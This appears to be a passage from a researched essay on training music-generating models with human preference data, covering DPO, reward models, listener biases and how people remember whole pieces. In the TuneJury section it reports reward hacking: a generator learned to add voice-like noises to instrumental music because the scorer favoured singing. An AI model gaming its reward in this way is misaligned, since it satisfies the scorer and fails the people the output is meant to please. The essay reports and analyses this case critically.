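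For this reason, Cideron and colleagues trained on user preferences last and only briefly, which worked better than training on all three rewards together. They also chose which version of each model to test by inspecting the scores and listening to the output. The win rates therefore reflect human judgement about when to stop training, as well as the reward model.

The team suggests collecting new choices on the tuned model's output and using them for further training. They didn't do this in the experiment, and the users had judged a different version of MusicLM from the one the team later trained. Herremans and Roy point out that the 300,000 choices remain private, which makes the result hard for others to reproduce.

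### Direct preference optimisation

MusicRL needed a reward model to score clips and a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the generator on those scores. Many newer systems use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of clips without a separate reward model.

DPO keeps the usual objective, reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. For any reward r, mathematicians can write down the policy that maximises this objective:

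π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to clip y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

So every policy implies a reward. A clip that the policy makes more probable than the reference model does has a high implied reward, and a clip that it makes less probable has a low one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both clips if they share a prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is a penalty that a computer can calculate directly from the policy's probabilities for the winning clip w and the losing clip l:

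penalty = −log σ( β·log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β·log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the implied chance that the listener prefers w is 50%. Suppose that training makes w 7.4 times as probable as before and l 7.4 times less probable. The logarithms are then +2 and −2. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.4, and the implied chance rises to 60%. With β at 0.5, the difference is 2, and it rises to 88%.

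A larger β thus lets the policy fit the listener's choice while staying closer to the reference model. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) explains that β plays the same role here as in reinforcement learning, and that the reference is usually the model from the previous training stage. Even a large change in a clip's probability requires only a small change per token. In a system with 50 tokens per second, a 30-second clip has 1,500 tokens, so making it 7.4 times as probable requires raising each token's probability by an average of 0.13%.

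DPO is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning, but its penalty depends only on a difference between the winning and losing clips. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the losing clip less probable without making the winning clip more probable. Also, if the pairs stay fixed, nobody judges the music the policy produces after it changes, which was the problem in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment.

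The word "preference" in the name can also mislead, because the pairs needn't come from people. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) describes a song generator trained with DPO on the best and worst songs in each batch, as judged by two automatic scorers. These are SongEval, which predicts musicians' ratings, and Audiobox-Aesthetics, which includes the Meta enjoyment predictor that Jonason and colleagues used.

*MR-FlowDPO* (2025) compares the two sources of pairs directly. It trained one copy of a model on 32,000 pairs annotated by people and another on 32,000 pairs selected by reward models. The human pairs raised the model's two automatic quality scores from 7.58 to 7.80 and from 6.90 to 7.21, and the automatic pairs raised them to 7.90 and 7.11. These results are close, but they are weak evidence that human annotation is a waste of money, because the scores were much the same kind of measure as those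 used to select the automatic pairs, which favoured those pairs. On a standard statistical measure of distance from real music, the model went from 0.78 to 0.82 with the human pairs and to 0.92 with the automatic pairs, so the human pairs kept its output closer to real music.

Training a music model on one automatic scorer can lower its scores on others. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked six clips per prompt with a single scorer, built DPO pairs from the ranking and used them to train MusicGen, a small open model. They did this separately for SongEval, Audiobox-Aesthetics and CLAP, which measures how well audio fits a caption. Every run raised the score it trained on and lowered at least one of the others. Training on Audiobox-Aesthetics produced the largest single gain but lowered both the SongEval and CLAP scores.

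### Expert rankings and commercial-scale systems

StepFun's StepAudio 3 Music, which generates songs of up to five and a half minutes, learned from human judgement. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) took about 500 prompts and made four variants of each, with different descriptions and lyrics. The model generated four candidates for each variant, or about 8,000 pieces of audio in total. Music experts ranked each group of four for musicality, melody and harmony, vocal performance, sound and fit to the request. The team kept the pair with the widest gap in preference from each group, which gave about 2,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

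That is less than a third of Gwern's number and under 1% of MusicRL's. But each pair should carry more information, because the two candidates share their lyrics and description and differ clearly in quality. This is close to what Gwern wished for in hindsight. The automatic scores changed as follows.

| Automatic measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Musicality (SongBench, out of 10) | 5.64 | 5.75 |
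| Average of seven SongBench scores | 6.54 | 6.64 |
| Enjoyment (Audiobox-Aesthetics, out of 10) | 7.63 | 7.71 |
| Production quality (Audiobox-Aesthetics, out of 10) | 8.27 | 8.39 |
| Fit to the description (MuQ-MuLan similarity) | 0.416 | 0.447 |

All five rose, though DPO had trained the model on the experts' rankings and not on any of these scores. This makes the result more credible than a gain on a score used in training. But the quality gains are about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, and listeners may not hear them. Small differences can still change a ranking. On enjoyment, the model would have placed just below Suno V5, a leading commercial generator that scored 7.68, before DPO, and it placed just above it afterward.

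StepAudio 3 Music earned a rating of 1105 and placed fourth in a public arena where people vote blind between two systems' tracks for the same prompt. Listeners were judging the finished model, which had also been trained on more than 100 million songs, so their votes can't show what the 2,000 pairs added. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the arena results don't validate their before-and-after comparison.

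*Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training the model with DPO on fixed pairs and then with a form of reinforcement learning on its own new output. In blind tests, professional raters preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5 in 55.4% of votes and to MiniMax Music 2.6 in 66.7%, and split almost evenly between it and the newer Suno V5.5. Here too, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the rival products also differ in data, size and design.

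Another Alibaba team made WanSong, a diffusion model, which produces audio by removing noise in many small steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, collected human preferences separately for musicality, accuracy of the lyrics and fit to the prompt, and trained a reward model for each. They applied DPO first, because it acts on every step from pure noise to finished audio and so can shape a song's overall structure. They then applied ReFL, which adjusts the generator directly to raise the reward model's score. ReFL works only in the last, low-noise steps, where it refines detail, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is easier to "hack".

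The results of their comparison with rivals depend heavily on the scorer. WanSong and Suno V5 both score 6.17 for musicality on SongBench, and they score 4.55 and 4.56 on SongEval. The WanSong team's own musicality scorer gives WanSong 5.49 and Suno V5 4.18. Chen and colleagues argue that their scorer is more trustworthy because it was trained on 80,000 human-annotated songs, compared with about 2,000 for SongEval and about 11,000 for SongBench. They may be right, but a scorer and a generator from the same team may also both reflect that team's idea of a good song, and only outside listeners could settle which explanation is correct.

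### TuneJury

A group without a popular website can pool public data instead. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained an open reward model on 17,554 pairs from four sources, including votes by visitors to a music arena, choices by paid crowdworkers and ratings by professional musicians. On 2,035 new pairs, the model picked the human favourite 70.9% of the time.

This is well above MusicRL's 60%, but the pairs were easier. MusicRL's pairs came from one model, while TuneJury's often came from systems of very different quality. TuneJury's accuracy was 67.4% on the largest source and 90.8% on pairs built from the musicians' ratings, where the team kept only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. It was right about 46% of the time when its two scores were almost equal and about 97% when they were furthest apart.

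Two of the researchers also judged 30 arena pairs blind. One agreed with the public's vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, and they agreed with each other on 26. TuneJury predicted 71.9% of arena votes correctly, so this tiny sample suggests that it predicts a stranger's choice about as well as a music researcher does.

TuneJury has at least one worrying bias. In a separate data set with four generators and a set of real recordings, human raters ranked the real music first for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third, behind two versions of MusicGen. Kim and colleagues point out that few of the training pairs contained real music, and that votes reflect tastes in genre and instruments as well as musicality.

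They then used TuneJury to improve generators without further human labels. In one experiment, a small model generated 900 clips, TuneJury selected the best 90, and the model trained on those. At the strongest setting, the average reward rose from −0.26 to +0.15. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap corresponds to listeners choosing the new clips about 60% of the time. The output also moved further from a reference set of real recordings. When the team repeated the procedure for several rounds at the gentlest setting, the reward began to fall, and by the third round it was below its starting value.

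Kim and colleagues suggest that this pattern, in which reward rises while the output drifts from real music, is evidence that TuneJury captures genuine preference, since random noise wouldn't produce it. This argument is weak because a scorer that simply gave loud drums higher scores would produce the same pattern. The evidence for the predicted 60% has the same gap, because TuneJury's accuracy was tested on ordinary clips and not on clips from a model trained to raise its scores.

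Five members of the team then built a small instrumental generator around TuneJury. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) labeled each of about 535,000 ten-second training clips with its TuneJury score, so that the finished model could take a desired score as part of its instructions. This is much like the five-star label that Gwern had doubted would work. Judging by TuneJury scores, the method partly worked. Requested scores correlated with the scores of the resulting clips at 0.44 to 0.52, depending on the design.

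Further training on the model's own best clips raised the average reward from 0.03 to 0.52, and was the only later step that had a statistically significant effect on the reward. A final round of DPO-style training did not measurably raise the reward, but it used pairs selected with CLAP for their fit to the prompt, so it didn't test human preferences.

The project also ran into a clear case of reward hacking. TuneJury tended to give higher scores to music with singing, so the generator learned to insert voice-like noises into instrumental music. The researchers fixed most of this by removing the vocals from the training music before scoring it, but they still had to run the finished output through vocal-removal software three times to clear the remaining traces. Automatic measures revealed the problem, but a listener would probably have noticed it within a few clips.

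### Short clips, heard once

Nearly all the human choices in these experiments were based on short clips. Gwern rated ten seconds of each tune, reasoning that a piece that starts badly is unlikely to become excellent. MusicRL's users heard 20 seconds. The crowdworkers who supplied most of TuneJury's training pairs heard ten-second clips of two tracks and had to pick one, with no option for a tie. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) describes how researchers collected those choices.

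Listeners can hear a poor recording or an ugly chord in a ten-second clip, but they can't judge whether a theme returns at the right moment or whether the ending is satisfying. Gwern's reasoning also works in only one direction, since a good opening doesn't guarantee a good piece. Reward models have the same limit. MusicRL scored its 30-second output by averaging the scores of the first and last 20 seconds, so no part of the reward depended on hearing the clip as a whole. StepAudio is a partial exception because its experts ranked the output of a model that writes full songs.

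None of these tests asked listeners to return to a piece after a week or play it ten times, as people do with music they love. Listeners may quickly tire of a tune they preferred on first hearing. Comparing separate pairs also can't show whether a model's outputs are too similar to each other. If a tuned model used the same attractive chord progression for every prompt, it could win all 101 comparisons, and a judge who heard only a few of them might never notice the repetition.

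Clips are short mostly because listening takes so long, the same bottleneck that Biles met with GenJam. Gwern's 7,429 ratings would have taken about 990 hours of listening instead of 41 with complete four-minute songs, and nearly 3,000 with three listens to each song.

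## How far do listeners agree, and what sways their ratings?

Listeners agree only loosely about short clips. Even the team that built MusicRL correctly guessed which of two clips a user had chosen only 60% of the time. Collecting more ratings removes only some of this disagreement. Several factors that affect ratings also have little to do with the composition.

### Noise, bias and taste

It helps to split a rating into four parts:

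rating = average appeal of the piece + the listener's own taste + bias + noise

Noise is the variation that would appear if the same person rated the same piece again, perhaps because their attention lapsed. Bias pushes ratings in one direction for a reason other than the composition, such as the volume. Taste is a lasting difference between people in what they like.

Averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of ratings. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, an average of 100 ratings is typically off by 0.2, and an average of 10,000 by 0.02. But if loud playback adds half a point to every rating of a piece, the average will be half a point too high no matter how many ratings it includes.

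Averaging ratings also hides differences of taste. Suppose half the listeners give a piece 9 and the other half give it 3. Its mean is 6, though nobody gave it that rating, and a piece that everyone rates 6 has the same mean. If the second piece rose to 6.1, training on the mean would favour it, even though half the listeners love the first. A larger sample would only make the estimates of the means more precise. Pairwise choices don't solve the problem, because half the listeners would pick each piece and the Bradley–Terry model would score the two equally. The spread of the ratings would show the split, but a reward based on the mean ignores that spread.

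It's hard to say how much of the disagreement in real data is taste and how much is noise, but noise can be substantial. In a listening test reported in *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music*, people judged original and remastered versions of pop recordings, and their answers weren't very consistent when the same music was repeated. In *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), 400 people rated three songs each after reading descriptions of the artists. The descriptions explained about 1% of the variation in liking. Differences between raters and between songs explained another 52%, though some of that reflects how people use the scale, since some rate everything generously. The remaining 46% mixes noise with people's tastes for particular songs. Separating the two would require repeat ratings of the same song by the same person, which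 few data sets contain.

### Pleasure and interest

What listeners rate also depends on the question they are asked. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that researchers usually reduce aesthetic quality to how much listeners like a piece or how interesting they find it.

A University of Cambridge project lists several sources of musical pleasure: basic properties of sound such as loudness and roughness, being moved, and patterns that challenge and reward the mind. *Changing the Tune* describes an early study in which people found music more pleasant the more strongly it made them feel, and this held for sadness as well as amusement.

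Interest depends more on what is new or puzzling. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in the 1960s and 1970s that people respond to a work's novelty, complexity and uncertainty. In his experiments, many of them with visual patterns, interest tended to keep rising with complexity after pleasure had levelled off or begun to fall. Later work by the psychologist Paul Silvia added that people must also feel able to make sense of a work to find it interesting. A fugue can therefore grip a listener who knows how fugues work but confuse one who doesn't.

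Which music listeners favor can depend on the question they are asked. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), people compared AI-generated and human-composed tracks meant to sound calm or upbeat. They preferred the AI music by 51% to 43%, but judged that the human-composed music worked better emotionally by 59% to 34%. A policy trained on their preferences would therefore learn something different from one trained on their judgments of emotional effect.

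### The inverted U

Berlyne also revived an idea of Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, that pleasure rises with the strength of a stimulus up to a point and then falls. Applied to music, this predicts an inverted U, in which people like moderately complex tunes best because very simple ones bore them and very complex ones confuse them. Berlyne proposed that this happens because growing arousal is rewarding at first, but sets off an aversive response that eventually outweighs the reward.

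To test this, researchers need to measure how surprising a piece is. They often average −log p over its notes, where p is the probability a statistical model gave each note before it arrived. These are the terms of the likelihood sum from the imitation stage with their signs reversed, so researchers can also use a base model to measure surprise. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model's probabilities, so a strong penalty tends to limit surprise, even if listeners would have enjoyed more of it.

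In *Deep Generative Models of Music Expectation*, Lizé Masclef and Keller (2023) tested whether liking follows an inverted U as surprise increases, using 44 people's ratings of 57 excerpts. They measured surprise with IDyOM, a standard model of melodic expectation, and with a diffusion model trained on audio. Liking followed an inverted U with both, and for the diffusion model the downward bend was clearly different from zero. But the curve explained only 24% of the variation in ratings with IDyOM and 6% with the diffusion model. They attribute the low figure to differences between listeners. A designer who rewarded only medium surprise would ignore most of what people's ratings depend on.

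Other evidence fits the curve less well. *Changing the Tune* cites a review by the psychologist Colin Martindale, which concluded that pleasure in the arts typically keeps rising with emotional activation. Both findings could be true, because a very complex piece may produce little emotional activation. The theory is also easy to defend against contrary results. If liking only rises or only falls in an experiment, a defender can say that all the music was on one side of the peak, so a fair test needs music from both sides.

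A piece's place on the curve can also change with context. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* (Albury, Bianco and colleagues, 2023) used 24 melodies from the Western repertoire and 24 plainer ones composed by researchers. Separate groups of about 80 people rated only the first set, only the second, or both mixed together, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Melodies | Liking, heard alone | Liking, heard mixed |
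|---|---|---|
| From the repertoire | 4.35 | 4.99 |
| Composed by researchers | 3.93 | 3.35 |

The gap between the sets grew from 0.42, which wasn't statistically significant, to 1.64, although the melodies were the same. People also found the plainer melodies more predictable when they heard them among the richer ones. A reward model that gives each clip a single score can't represent this effect of context. The effect also makes ratings from different stages of training hard to compare, since a clip that stood out among the base model's output may seem ordinary among the output of an improved policy. Pairwise choices at least make explicit what each clip is being compared with.

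### Loudness and familiarity

Loudness sways listeners most clearly in side-by-side comparisons. Ronan, Sazdov and Ward (2014), in *Loudness Normalisation*, explain that when people hear the same track at two volumes, they think the louder version sounds better, partly because the ear picks up more of the lowest and highest frequencies at higher volume. Expert listeners have reported extra depth and spaciousness from a difference of 0.2 decibels.

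The effect of loudness is less clear when people rate tracks one at a time. Inglis (2011), in *Is Loud Music Better?*, put three songs through a commercial review service, each at its original volume, 3 decibels quieter and 6 decibels quieter. About 80 reviewers rated each version. Each song's overall ratings differed by no more than about 5%, which is how much the service's results vary when it tests the same track twice. Other scores sometimes rose with loudness and sometimes fell. The loudest version of the jazz track scored highest for market potential, but the quietest version of the electronica track scored 13% higher than the loudest. With only three songs and several scores for each, some of these differences may be due to chance. Tereping also found no correlation between loudness and overall pleasantness in tests with live music at a concert hall in Tallinn.

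Unfortunately, preference training relies on side-by-side comparisons, but the precautions are easy to take. For its listening test, *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026) matched the loudness of all the clips, recruited people with experience of such tests, and presented every pair twice in case unsure listeners favoured the letter A or B.

Production can affect ratings even when the volume is matched. When Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde gave 130 listeners pairs of clips at equal loudness, the listeners preferred moderate dynamic range compression (which narrows the gap between loud and soft) to none. A policy that generates audio can therefore gain reward by changing the mix without changing the composition. Lerch and colleagues warn that an inexperienced listener asked about "quality" may well confuse the quality of the music with that of the recording.

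Familiarity is harder to control. Wilson and Fazenda, in *Relationship between hedonic preference and audio quality in tests of music production*, report that people's preferences are strongly related to how well they know the music, which depends on their own history. With unfamiliar music, preference and judged quality overlap much more. This helps with rating generated clips, because nobody has heard them before. But a new clip can still use familiar chords and sounds, and loudness matching doesn't remove their influence on ratings.

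### Other people's choices

Listeners also copy one another. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started from zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so without copying they should have produced much the same hits.

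A song's share of the downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Success was also more unequal among songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

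*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 people in which the researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole.

A bigger sample can't fix this, because the square-root rule assumes that people's errors are independent, and here each person's choice influences the next. Adding visitors to one world would mostly measure that world's chance outcomes more precisely. Play counts from a streaming service also come from a single world, and marketing and playlists influence them too, so they make a poor reward even though there are billions of them. Private ratings with no visible counts avoid most of the problem. Privacy may matter for AI music in particular, since researchers at the University of Dayton found in 2026 that people liked AI-generated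 songs but didn't want others to see that they did.

### Being told that AI made it

The best-controlled experiments on AI labels play people the same audio and change only what they are told about its origin. He and Sun (2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners' responses to AI music in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*. An AI label often lowered liking and perceived quality and affected arousal less consistently, but in some cases it had no effect or a positive one.

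In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used 76 tracks from two AI generators. They told one group of listeners that the tracks were AI-generated and another that they were film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess whether a person or an AI had composed each one. Average liking was 2.88 out of 5 with the AI label, 3.18 with the soundtrack label and 2.87 among the guessers, so suspecting that a track is AI-generated may lower liking as much as being told it is.

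After adjusting for attitudes to AI, personality and musical background, Stammer and colleagues estimated the advantage of the soundtrack label at 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.43. They conclude that attitudes to AI, more than the label, drove the difference. That conclusion is doubtful because they assigned people to groups at random, which should balance attitudes, and measured attitudes after the music, when the label could already have affected them. A modest label effect fits the results at least as well as no effect. The choice of generator made a larger difference, with Suno tracks scoring 0.59 points above Stable Audio tracks.

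Fleckenstein and colleagues found that an AI label had no significant effect on how much British and American listeners liked three songs with Norwegian vocals, which they couldn't understand. With neutral descriptions of the artist, liking was 4.1 points out of 100 lower for songs labeled as AI, but the interval runs from 10.1 points lower to 1.9 higher. Describing the artist as immoral, for example as a singer accused of bullying stagehands, lowered liking by 8.4 points.

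In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026), 300 people listened to piano clips labelled as human or AI. They imagined a story during 57% of the clips labelled as human and 50% of those labelled as AI. They also found the stories less engaging under the AI label (3.23 against 3.42 out of 6). Whether a human or AI had actually composed the clip made no clear difference.

The effect of an AI label also seems to depend on genre. *AI composer bias* reports that the label made people like classical excerpts less but had no effect on electronic music. Hedrih (2025), in *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*, describes a study in Singapore in which listeners rated AI-generated pop songs higher for positive emotions when the songs carried the AI label.

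A uniform dislike of AI music would not harm preference training. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gaps between scores, so taking half a point off every clip changes nothing. But the dislike can bias training when some clips arouse more suspicion than others. Among listeners in Stammer and colleagues' study who guessed tracks' origins, a track's average liking correlated at 0.78 with how human they thought it was. People may mark down what sounds artificial, or they may assume that anything they enjoy must be human. If they mark down what sounds artificial, training partly rewards a model for passing as human.

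In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, 32 of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track thought that a person had composed it. This is weak evidence that the belief influenced their preference, unless the people who disliked the track were more likely to recognize it as AI-generated.

### Composing to the average

The artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid polled people in various countries about what they most and least wanted in a painting, then made paintings based on the average answers. New Music USA's *The Most Wanted and Unwanted Songs* describes two pieces that the composer David Soldier based on a similar survey about music. The Most Wanted Song is a love song in an R&B style for a medium-sized group, with moderate length, tempo, volume and pitch range. The Most Unwanted Song lasts about 25 minutes and has bagpipes, an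 accordion and an operatic soprano who raps.

Soldier predicted that 72% of listeners would "uncontrollably" enjoy the Most Wanted Song and that no more than 200 people in the world would enjoy the Most Unwanted Song. New Music USA's columnist played both to several classes at the Peabody conservatory and found nobody who enjoyed the Most Wanted Song. Most students were delighted by the first few minutes of the Most Unwanted Song, though none claimed to have sat through all of it.

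This is an artwork based on a poll, not a controlled experiment. Soldier decided how to turn the answers into music, nobody compared the songs with others he might have written without the poll, and conservatory students are not representative of the public that answered it.

The songs show the danger of averaging people's answers about separate features. Suppose half of listeners want a tempo of 60 beats a minute and half want 140. The average is 100, which nobody asked for. Training on ratings is less crude, because people rate whole pieces and the model moves to the middle only if the middle scores well. Say each listener gives 9 to their ideal tempo and 1 to the other group's, so that either extreme averages 5. If listeners tolerate some departure from their ideal, they might all give 100 beats a minute a 7, and the compromise would score best. Fussier listeners might all give it a 3,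 in which case the model would score higher by pleasing just one group. Averaged ratings can therefore produce either bland music or music for one faction, depending on how quickly people's liking falls as music departs from their ideal.

### Better samples, trained raters and personal models

A defender of ratings can reply that most of these faults have remedies. Large samples average out noise. Matching loudness and hiding labels and download counts removes known biases. Trained raters should be more consistent and better at judging the composition separately from the recording. Personal reward models, which predict one listener's ratings instead of the average, can account for differences in taste.

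The gain from personal models could be large. Suppose half the audience rates one piece 9 and the rest rate it 3, while a second piece gets the reverse. A single policy trained on the average rating averages 6 with either piece, but two personal models could give every listener a 9. Lizé Masclef and Keller recommend modelling listeners individually for this reason. The playlist experiment by Kondoh and colleagues gives the idea some support, because playlists tailored to please each listener and updated using EEG clearly beat those meant to do the opposite. But the experiment didn't test playlists chosen by a model of average taste, so it doesn't show that personal models do better than one.

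Personal models are also noisier, because each learns from only one person's ratings. Gwern spent more than 40 hours rating tunes and still didn't get a better generator. A practical compromise is to train one model on everyone's ratings and then adjust it with a few dozen from each person, but so few ratings can capture only broad preferences.

Musically trained raters share tastes of their own, and a policy trained on an expert panel's ratings would learn those tastes as if everyone held them. Musical training also doesn't stop labels from swaying people's ratings. He and Sun describe an experiment in which listeners liked identical piano performances less when they thought an AI was playing, and musical expertise made no significant difference to the effect.

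A model trained on one listener's ratings will still learn that person's prejudices along with their taste, including a fondness for whatever sounds familiar. The ratings will still depend on what else the person heard in the session. Somebody also has to decide whether to ask about pleasure or interest, because collecting more ratings can't settle that choice.

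## What do moment-by-moment ratings miss about a whole piece?

Moment-by-moment ratings miss the extra weight listeners give to the most intense moment and the ending when they look back on a piece. Apart from that weighting, their memory of the piece is closer to an average of its moments than to a sum. A single rating of the whole piece captures the extra weight, but it may not capture much long-range form. In several experiments, listeners rated reordered pieces about as highly as the originals.

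### From moments to memory

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues compared what people feel during an experience with how they judge it afterwards. In one trial of an experiment, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial involved more total pain, yet most people chose to repeat it. Kahneman's explanation, called the peak–end rule, is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense and final moments and largely ignore how long it lasted.

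Rozin, Rozin and Goldberg (2004) tested the rule on music in *The Feeling of Music Past*. Twenty students heard excerpts of 23 to 76 seconds, by composers and performers from Purcell to Queen, plus a favourite piece of their own. They listened to each excerpt once, then heard it again while pressing a button, harder when they felt more. A computer recorded the pressure ten times a second. Straight afterwards they pressed the button again to show how intense the whole excerpt had been.

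In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) thought such short excerpts were a poor substitute for normal listening. They played 11 complete songs to 54 students. The songs were chosen to be unfamiliar and lasted from three to almost eight minutes. The students heard each song once, moving a slider as they listened. After hearing all 11, they rated each song's overall intensity, with a 20-second snippet to remind them which it was. The analysis used 507 of these overall ratings.

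The table shows how well different summaries of the momentary readings predicted remembered intensity. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none.

| Summary of the momentary readings | Rozin and colleagues | Schäfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Peak | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Ending | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Peak and ending combined | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sum | 0.55 | 0.74 |
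| Beginning | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The sum predicted remembered intensity poorly for the excerpts because the sum grows with length and remembered intensity doesn't. Rozin and colleagues included two versions of a Purcell aria, one of which was the other played twice. The students remembered both as equally intense, but a reward that adds up readings would be roughly twice as high for the longer one. The sum did better with whole songs, probably because most lasted about four minutes, so a song with a high average nearly always had a high sum too.

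The results differ mainly on how well the peak predicts memory. It did about as well as the average for excerpts, but for whole songs the average did clearly better than the peak alone and slightly better than the peak and ending together. Schäfer and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates what each predictor adds when the others stay fixed. The average got a weight of 0.59 and the peak–end measure 0.26. These two measures correlated at 0.90, so the exact split is less certain than it looks.

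Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. A five-second climax fills an eighth of a 40-second excerpt but about a fiftieth of a four-minute song. The students with the button knew what was coming, because they had just heard the excerpt, and they gave their overall judgement while the ending was fresh. Schäfer and colleagues delayed the overall judgement to weaken the ending's influence. But their snippets may have biased the judgement in another way, since people heard 20 seconds of a song immediately before judging all of it.

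Both experiments measured the intensity of feeling, not pleasure or quality. Remembered intensity correlated with liking, at an average of 0.66 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second, but pleasure could follow a different rule. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the beginning would matter much more for pleasure, because people decide within seconds whether they like a song. Researchers tend to discard those first seconds from a slider trace.

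### Which piece wins?

Suppose listeners rate two pieces in six segments each. Piece A gets 6 every time. Piece B gets 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 and 9. The table also includes B with its segments in reverse order, on the unrealistic assumption that each segment keeps its rating. The last row combines the average and the peak–end score in a ratio of about 69 to 31, based on Schäfer and colleagues' weights. This is only a rough use of the weights, because they apply to standardised scores.

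| Rule for combining the ratings | A | B | B backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| Average | 6.00 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Mean of peak and ending | 6.00 | 9.00 | 6.50 |
| Mixture | 6.00 | 6.80 | 6.04 |

A policy trained on the sum or the average would learn to write more pieces like A, while one trained on either of the other rules would learn to write more like B. B scores higher than A once the peak–end score has more than about 5% of the weight. Because the sum and the average ignore order, they also don't give the policy any extra reward for putting its best music at the end.

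The peak–end score would be a poor training reward, because a piece rated 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 scores the same as B. The rule describes fairly well how people remember music that composers wrote without trying to maximize that score, and in such music a strong climax usually comes with decent material around it. A policy rewarded only for its climax and last bars would gain nothing from writing decent material anywhere else.

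Rozin and colleagues' own formula has a similar problem. They noticed that moments much more intense than the ones just before them had a strong influence on memory, and they proposed that remembered intensity is proportional to

Σ m(t) × ln(t) × ln(m(t)) × (m(t) − m(t−1))

where m(t) is the intensity at moment t. The two logarithms give more weight to late moments and intense ones, and the last factor gives more weight to sudden rises. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the memories of ten students whose data hadn't gone into the formula, compared with 0.81 for the peak alone.

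Alexander Rozin applied it to the slow movement of Borodin's Second String Quartet, which he remembers fondly although his attention always wanders about two thirds of the way through. He rated its seven sections 8, 7, 4, 6, 9, 2 and 8. When he replaced the 2 with an imaginary 8, the movement's predicted memory score fell slightly, from 22.53 to 22.43, because the last section no longer contrasted with the one before it. Rozin and colleagues conclude that composers shouldn't try to make every moment gripping.

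That's sensible advice for composers, but it would be dangerous as a reward function because the policy could increase its reward by making a passage worse. Taken literally, the formula also gives no credit to a moment exactly as intense as the one before, so it implies that listeners would remember almost nothing of piece A. Schäfer and colleagues found that variation in a song's intensity did not improve their predictions, although they measured the overall spread of the readings, not sudden rises.

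A safer method is to collect both kinds of rating and fit the rule for combining them to judgements of whole pieces. That makes the remembered experience the target. Rozin and colleagues give a practical reason for this: whether people replay a piece or recommend it depends on how they remember it. But in the ice-water experiment, people chose the longer trial because of how they remembered it, and got more pain as a result. Training only on memories may likewise produce music that people remember fondly but don't much enjoy while listening.

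### Music in the wrong order

Judgements of a whole piece should at least reflect whether it is coherent. Composers and theorists have long assumed that coherence matters. Themes return, the music leaves its home key and comes back, and a passage depends on what came earlier for its effect. The simplest way to test this assumption is to reorder the parts of a piece and see whether listeners like it less.

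Vladimir Konečni and his colleagues played the movements of a Beethoven sonata, and then Bach's *Goldberg Variations*, in altered orders, and listeners' enjoyment hardly changed. The musicologist Robert Batt objected that whole movements and variations were too large as units and that the tests needed musically trained listeners. He suggested rearranging sections within a single movement, such as the first movement of Mozart's Symphony No. 40. Karno and Konečni followed his suggestions in 1992. According to *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception* (Tillmann and Bigand, 2004), neither non-musicians nor music students rated the original and altered versions significantly differently for interest, pleasingness, overall structure or desire to own a recording.

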